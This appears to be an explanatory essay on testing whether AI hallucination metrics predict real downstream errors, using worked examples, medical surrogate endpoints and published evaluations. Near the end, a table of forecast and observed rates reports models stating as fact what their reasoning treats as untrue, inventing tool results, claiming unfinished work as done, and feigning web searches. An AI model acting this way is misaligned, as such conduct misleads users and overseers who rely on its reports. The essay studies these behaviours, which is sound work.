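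For court filings, researchers could draw a random sample and look up every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. If 10 of 1,000 filings cited a case that didn't exist, the rate would be 1%, plus or minus about 0.6 points. This rate would cover all filings, including those written without AI, because filers rarely disclose whether they used it. Repeating the check a year later would show whether invented citations had become more common, even if courts had become better at catching them.

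## Testing a hallucination metric against downstream errors

A random check of court filings would show how often invented citations reach a court, but a law firm choosing an AI tool needs to know its likely error rate before it files anything. What the firm usually has is a hallucination metric from somebody else's test, such as a claim support rate or a risk score. Whether the metric counts unsupported or false statements, it is useful to the firm only if it helps to predict downstream errors. Evaluators can check this with three tests, in rising order of difficulty:

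- **Ranking:** do outputs with worse scores lead to more downstream errors?
- **Added information:** does the metric still help if the evaluator already knows simple things, such as the length of the output and the type of task?
- **Intervention:** when a change to the system improves the metric, do downstream errors fall?

No published study seems to have run any of the three tests on a hallucination metric with downstream errors, judged independently of the metric, as the outcome. The few that come close test a different kind of score or use a different outcome.

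### Setting up the study

Suppose the shop's assistant now drafts replies to customers, and a member of staff checks each draft before sending it. The evaluators first write down what counts as a downstream error, such as any case where, within 30 days, a customer takes a wrong step or the shop pays the wrong amount because of something the reply stated or left out. The definition should include omissions because a system can improve its support score by deleting text. Writing the definition in advance stops the evaluators from trying several outcomes and reporting the one that best matches the metric.

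The result can depend on which outcome the metric is tested against. *EVIDENT* (2026) tested AI agents that use websites for people. The strongest agent, from Google's Gemini family, succeeded in 83.2% of its tasks, but only 48.6% of the tasks were successes backed by evidence it had seen along the way. In one run, an agent recommended a data analytics course on Coursera as suitable for beginners without opening the course's page. A metric that flags this answer has raised a false alarm if the outcome is task success, but it may have been right if the outcome is whether the user ends up on a suitable course.

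Next, the evaluators draw a random sample of real tasks. They compute the metric for every reply and store it, with the cut-off for flagging, before anyone knows the outcome. Experts, in this case experienced customer service managers, then read the later emails and payment records and decide whether a downstream error occurred. They must not see the metric, because a flag could influence a borderline decision. Two experts should judge some of the same cases so the evaluators can report how often the experts agree.

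The experts have to judge unflagged replies as well as flagged ones to find what the metric missed. Staff shouldn't see the flags during the study, because they would correct many of the flagged replies before sending them. Those replies would then cause few errors, and a good metric would look useless. Where hiding a warning would be unsafe, as with drug doses, experts can judge the uncorrected drafts instead, but they then have to guess what would have happened if staff had sent them.

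### Ranking replies by downstream error

Suppose the shop follows 2,000 replies and gets these results:

| | Downstream error | No downstream error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 1,660 | 1,700 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The metric's precision is 60 out of 300, or 20%, and its recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The error rate among unflagged replies is 40 out of 1,700, or about 2.4%. A flagged reply is therefore more than eight times as likely to lead to an error, so the metric passes the ranking test. If staff checked the 300 flagged replies again, they would read five replies for every error they could prevent, and 40 errors would still occur.

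Judging all 2,000 outcomes is expensive, so the shop might have experts judge only the 300 flagged replies and a random 300 of the others. The experts would expect to find about 7 errors in the unflagged sample. Each reply in that sample represents about 5.7 unflagged replies, so the shop would correctly estimate about 40 missed errors. But because this estimate is based on only 7 errors, the 95% interval for recall runs from roughly 43% to 79%.

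If the experts found no errors in those 300, the true rate among unflagged replies could still be near 1%, because a 1% rate has about a 5% chance of producing no errors in 300 cases (0.99³⁰⁰). At that rate, the 1,700 replies would contain about 17 errors. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in *n* cases rules out rates above about 3 ÷ *n*, so it takes about 3,000 cases without an error to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

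The published study with the most convincing outcome, *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), concerns sales technique rather than hallucination. Chen and colleagues had a language model score 60 conversations between human sales staff and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, then compared the scores with records of who had paid. The correlation with payment was 0.37 for finding out what the customer needed and 0.02 for remembering earlier parts of the conversation. It was 0.27 for an equally weighted total of all seven scores, which Chen and colleagues explain by the useless scores diluting the useful ones. That is plausible, but with 60 conversations the interval around 0.37 runs from about 0.1 to 0.6, so the total may be no worse than the best single score. If the judge model also read the end of each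 conversation, the text may have included customers agreeing to buy, in which case the scores weren't independent of the outcome.

The pilot study covered only 14 conversations, some conducted by people and some by an AI agent. Higher scores went with worse outcomes, but none of the AI agent's conversations ended in a sale, so this pattern came largely from the difference between the two groups.

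In the audit of industrial workflows, Badave and colleagues found a correlation of −0.79 between hallucination and task completion, but their definitions of the two overlap. Kamelhar's system already uses a groundedness score to trigger a rewrite when a report scores below 0.80 and further investigation by the agents when it scores below 0.65. The published tests don't show whether low-scoring reports mislead the engineers who read them.

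### Length and task type

A metric can pass the ranking test without containing any information that the shop didn't already have. Here are the same 2,000 replies, divided by type:

| | Flagged | Errors among flagged | Not flagged | Errors among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long replies about disputes | 300 | 60 (20%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Short replies | 0 | none | 1,600 | 20 (1.25%) |
| All | 300 | 60 (20%) | 1,700 | 40 (2.4%) |

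The metric flags most of the long replies and none of the short ones. Within each type, it doesn't distinguish replies that lead to errors from those that don't. The shop could get the same benefit by having staff take more care with disputes.

To test whether a hallucination metric helps predict downstream errors, evaluators fit one model that predicts those errors from reply length and task type, and another that also includes the metric. They compare the two on replies that were not used to fit either model. If the second model predicts no better, the metric adds nothing to length and task type.

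Length is a surprisingly strong predictor of hallucination. *HalluCXR* (2026) examined AI models' descriptions of chest X-rays and found that the hallucinated ones were considerably longer. Length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence, the question type and the case type raised it only to 0.858. However, the paper also reports an AUROC of 0.782 for length across all models. The two figures should match if both simply rank descriptions by length. If 0.782 is the fairer baseline, the other information raised the AUROC by 0.076 rather than 0.015.

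*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a similar result for short factual questions. Simple measures based on answer length matched or beat several elaborate hallucination detectors, including semantic entropy. The study counted refusals as hallucinations, and refusals may differ in length from real answers, which could explain part of the result. Both studies tried to predict hallucinations, not downstream errors, but they still show that any new metric should have to outperform measures based on answer length.

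Adjusting for length can also reverse a comparison between systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card reports results on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions. GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1, but GPT-5.1's answers were much longer. After a penalty for length, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7.

In the matchmaking study, Chen and colleagues found that scores for pacing (judging when to press on and when to wait) still predicted payment after they controlled for conversation length. That is a modest success for a measure of sales technique, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent check for a hallucination metric.

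### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Even a metric that predicts errors better than length does may be a poor guide to whether a change to the system helps. In medicine, for example, doctors in the 1980s gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with more irregular beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

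The number of irregular beats was a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about. It predicted deaths, so it passed the ranking test, but it failed the intervention test because the drugs also affected survival in other ways.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter condition for surrogates. Once a patient's surrogate value is known, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction of the outcome. For the shop, this would mean that replies with the same score lead to errors equally often, whichever version of the assistant wrote them. If, for example, 2.4% of the old version's unflagged replies lead to errors but 4% of the new version's do, the new version could get fewer flags and still cause more errors.

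Prentice's condition is a good check on a single comparison, but *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) proves that a score can meet it in every past experiment and still not help predict whether a new change will improve the outcome. This could happen if a higher score went with better outcomes in some experiments and worse ones in others. A score can also fail the condition every time but predict the effect of each change perfectly.

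### Errors that reviewers miss

For AI output, an important reason why a metric and an outcome can come apart is that reviewers catch some errors and nobody acts on some of the rest:

downstream error rate = share of outputs with an error × share of those that reviewers miss × share of missed errors that somebody acts on

Suppose 20% of the shop's replies contain an error, staff miss half of these, and customers act on half of what staff miss. The downstream error rate is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. Out of 2,000 replies, 400 would contain an error, staff would miss 200 of those, and customers would act on 100.

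Suppose the 200 errors that staff caught were all obvious and the 200 they missed were all convincing. If a new version of the assistant stops making the obvious errors, its hallucination rate falls from 20% to 10%, but downstream errors stay at 100 because staff were already catching the obvious ones. If customers also came to trust the replies more and acted on 60% of the missed errors, downstream errors would rise to 120. A metric that detected every error would pass the ranking test with both versions, but the drop in the measured rate would wrongly suggest that downstream errors had fallen too.

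Research on how people use AI advice suggests this concern is realistic. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments. In one, by Si and colleagues (2024), a language model helped people check whether claims were true, but when it was convincingly wrong, they did worse than they would have without it. Other studies found that people relied on answers differently when a model expressed uncertainty, and that they judged answers more faithful when the wording resembled their own or the source's. Explanations reduced overreliance if they made checking easier, but not if they only looked authoritative.

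Even people whose task is to find errors miss many of them, as the annotators of medical replies and the specialists checking research reports did. Staff clearing a queue of emails would probably do no better. The shop could test this by planting known errors in some drafts, half worded confidently and half hedged, and counting how many of each kind staff catch. Software would have to stop any planted error from reaching a customer. Staff who know about the exercise may check more carefully than usual, which could inflate the catch rate.

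Asking users how reliable a system seems is easier than these tests but can't replace them, because a user fooled by a convincing error will presumably rate it as accurate. Müller and colleagues built a ten-question scale for collecting such ratings and tried it with 193 people. Participants gave lower ratings for how easily they could verify an answer's sources than for its accuracy, which is useful to a designer. But Müller and colleagues stress that nobody has yet compared the ratings with an objective measure of hallucination.

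### Measuring the effect of a change

The direct way to run the intervention test is to assign customers at random to the old or the new version and count downstream errors in both groups. Random assignment also deals with mistakes that customers would have made anyway, because both groups should contain about the same number. If the error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of replies needed for each version is approximately

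*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. Detecting a fall from 5% to 3% takes about 1,500 replies per version, and a fall from 5% to 4% takes about 6,700. The shop would need more replies if it assigned whole staff members to one version, since some people check more carefully than others. With 20 replies per person and a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes for the same person, the required number of replies nearly doubles.

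Such an experiment shows whether one change helped. To rely on the metric instead of running an experiment each time, a company needs a record of many past changes, with the effect of each on both the metric and downstream errors. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, describes how to use such a record to decide what to do with a new change. The company releases the change if the score improves enough, drops it if the score falls enough, and otherwise runs an A/B test, a randomised comparison with real users.

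In the main worked example, a company has a record of 200 past changes to its customer support agent. The true effects on the score explain 60% of the variation in the true effects on customers, but measurement noise lowers the apparent share to 24%. An analyst who didn't correct for noise would wrongly conclude that the score is nearly useless. Even with the correction and a fairly strong link, the company can use the rule to decide on only about a fifth of changes without an A/B test, if it accepts at most a 10% risk that a released change does no good or causes harm.

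The example also suggests why nobody has done this for hallucination. In it, each past experiment measured the effect on customers with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. For an outcome that occurs about 5% of the time, that precision requires roughly 10,500 replies per version, or over four million for 200 experiments. Experts can't judge that many replies, so only a large service that automatically records an outcome, such as repeat complaints, could build such a record.

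Schultzberg tried the method on 183 real experiments with headlines from the news site Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. After correction for noise, the ratings explained about 2% of the variation in clicks. Under the rule, a headline could skip an A/B test only if its rating improved by 134 points, but the largest possible improvement was 100, so every headline went to a test. The weak link is unsurprising, since a clear headline isn't necessarily an appealing one. The ratings were already precise, and more precision wouldn't have made them much more useful.

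Two further problems apply directly to hallucination metrics. One is the familiar problem of a judge that treats two systems differently. In Schultzberg's example, a real improvement of 2 points looks like a fall of 0.25 points because the judge recognises good outputs 3 percentage points less often when they come from the new version. The other is that a company that releases changes on the score alone stops learning how they affect customers, so its data won't show whether the link between score and outcome has weakened. Schultzberg proposes running A/B tests on a random share of the changes that would otherwise have skipped them.

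A small sample of trusted labels can reduce the cost of such checks. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used one to calibrate a cheap judge's scores for five versions of a chatbot. With trusted labels for 5% of the answers, the method ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Uncertainty intervals based on the judge's raw scores never contained the true value. The method also uses trusted labels to test whether the calibration still holds for each new version, and it produced no estimate for a version designed to fool the judge. The experiment used general chatbot prompts, so a shop would have to replace the trusted labels with recorded downstream errors.

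### Forecasts checked after release

Before linking a metric to downstream errors, a developer can at least check whether a rate measured before release matches the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI does this with a method called deployment simulation. Software takes real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. An automatic grader counts unwanted behaviour in the new replies. After release, the same grader counts unwanted behaviour in real conversations with the new model.

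OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that these forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The worst forecasts were off by a factor of ten or more. The GPT-5.6 system card reports a lower median factor of 1.2, but this comes from comparing a simulation of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5's own real conversations. It measures how realistic the simulation is, and only for disallowed content such as harassment. OpenAI also says in the card that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

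The forecasts for GPT-5.4 did cover some behaviour close to hallucination. These are rates per 100,000 replies from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

| Behaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
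| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not done | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for tool results correctly anticipated a threefold rise. The forecast for fabricated facts was worse than assuming no change, because it predicted a rate less than half of GPT-5.2's, but the rate rose by a fifth. Across all 20 kinds of behaviour, the simulation did no better on average than assuming no change. Williams and colleagues had revised these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the team looked at the results.

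They point out that the simulation did better on the 11 kinds of behaviour whose rates changed by at least half, beating the assumption of no change on 8 of them. This comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to be badly wrong about behaviour selected for having changed. Developers do care most about large changes, but before release they don't know which kinds of behaviour will change that much.

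The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Because the same grader produces both the forecast and the observed rate, an error it always misses would be absent from both. The results show how well a test predicts what a model will write, but not whether anyone acted on a fabricated fact. To find that out, OpenAI would have to follow up a random sample of users who received replies containing fabricated facts, along with a sample of users who didn't.
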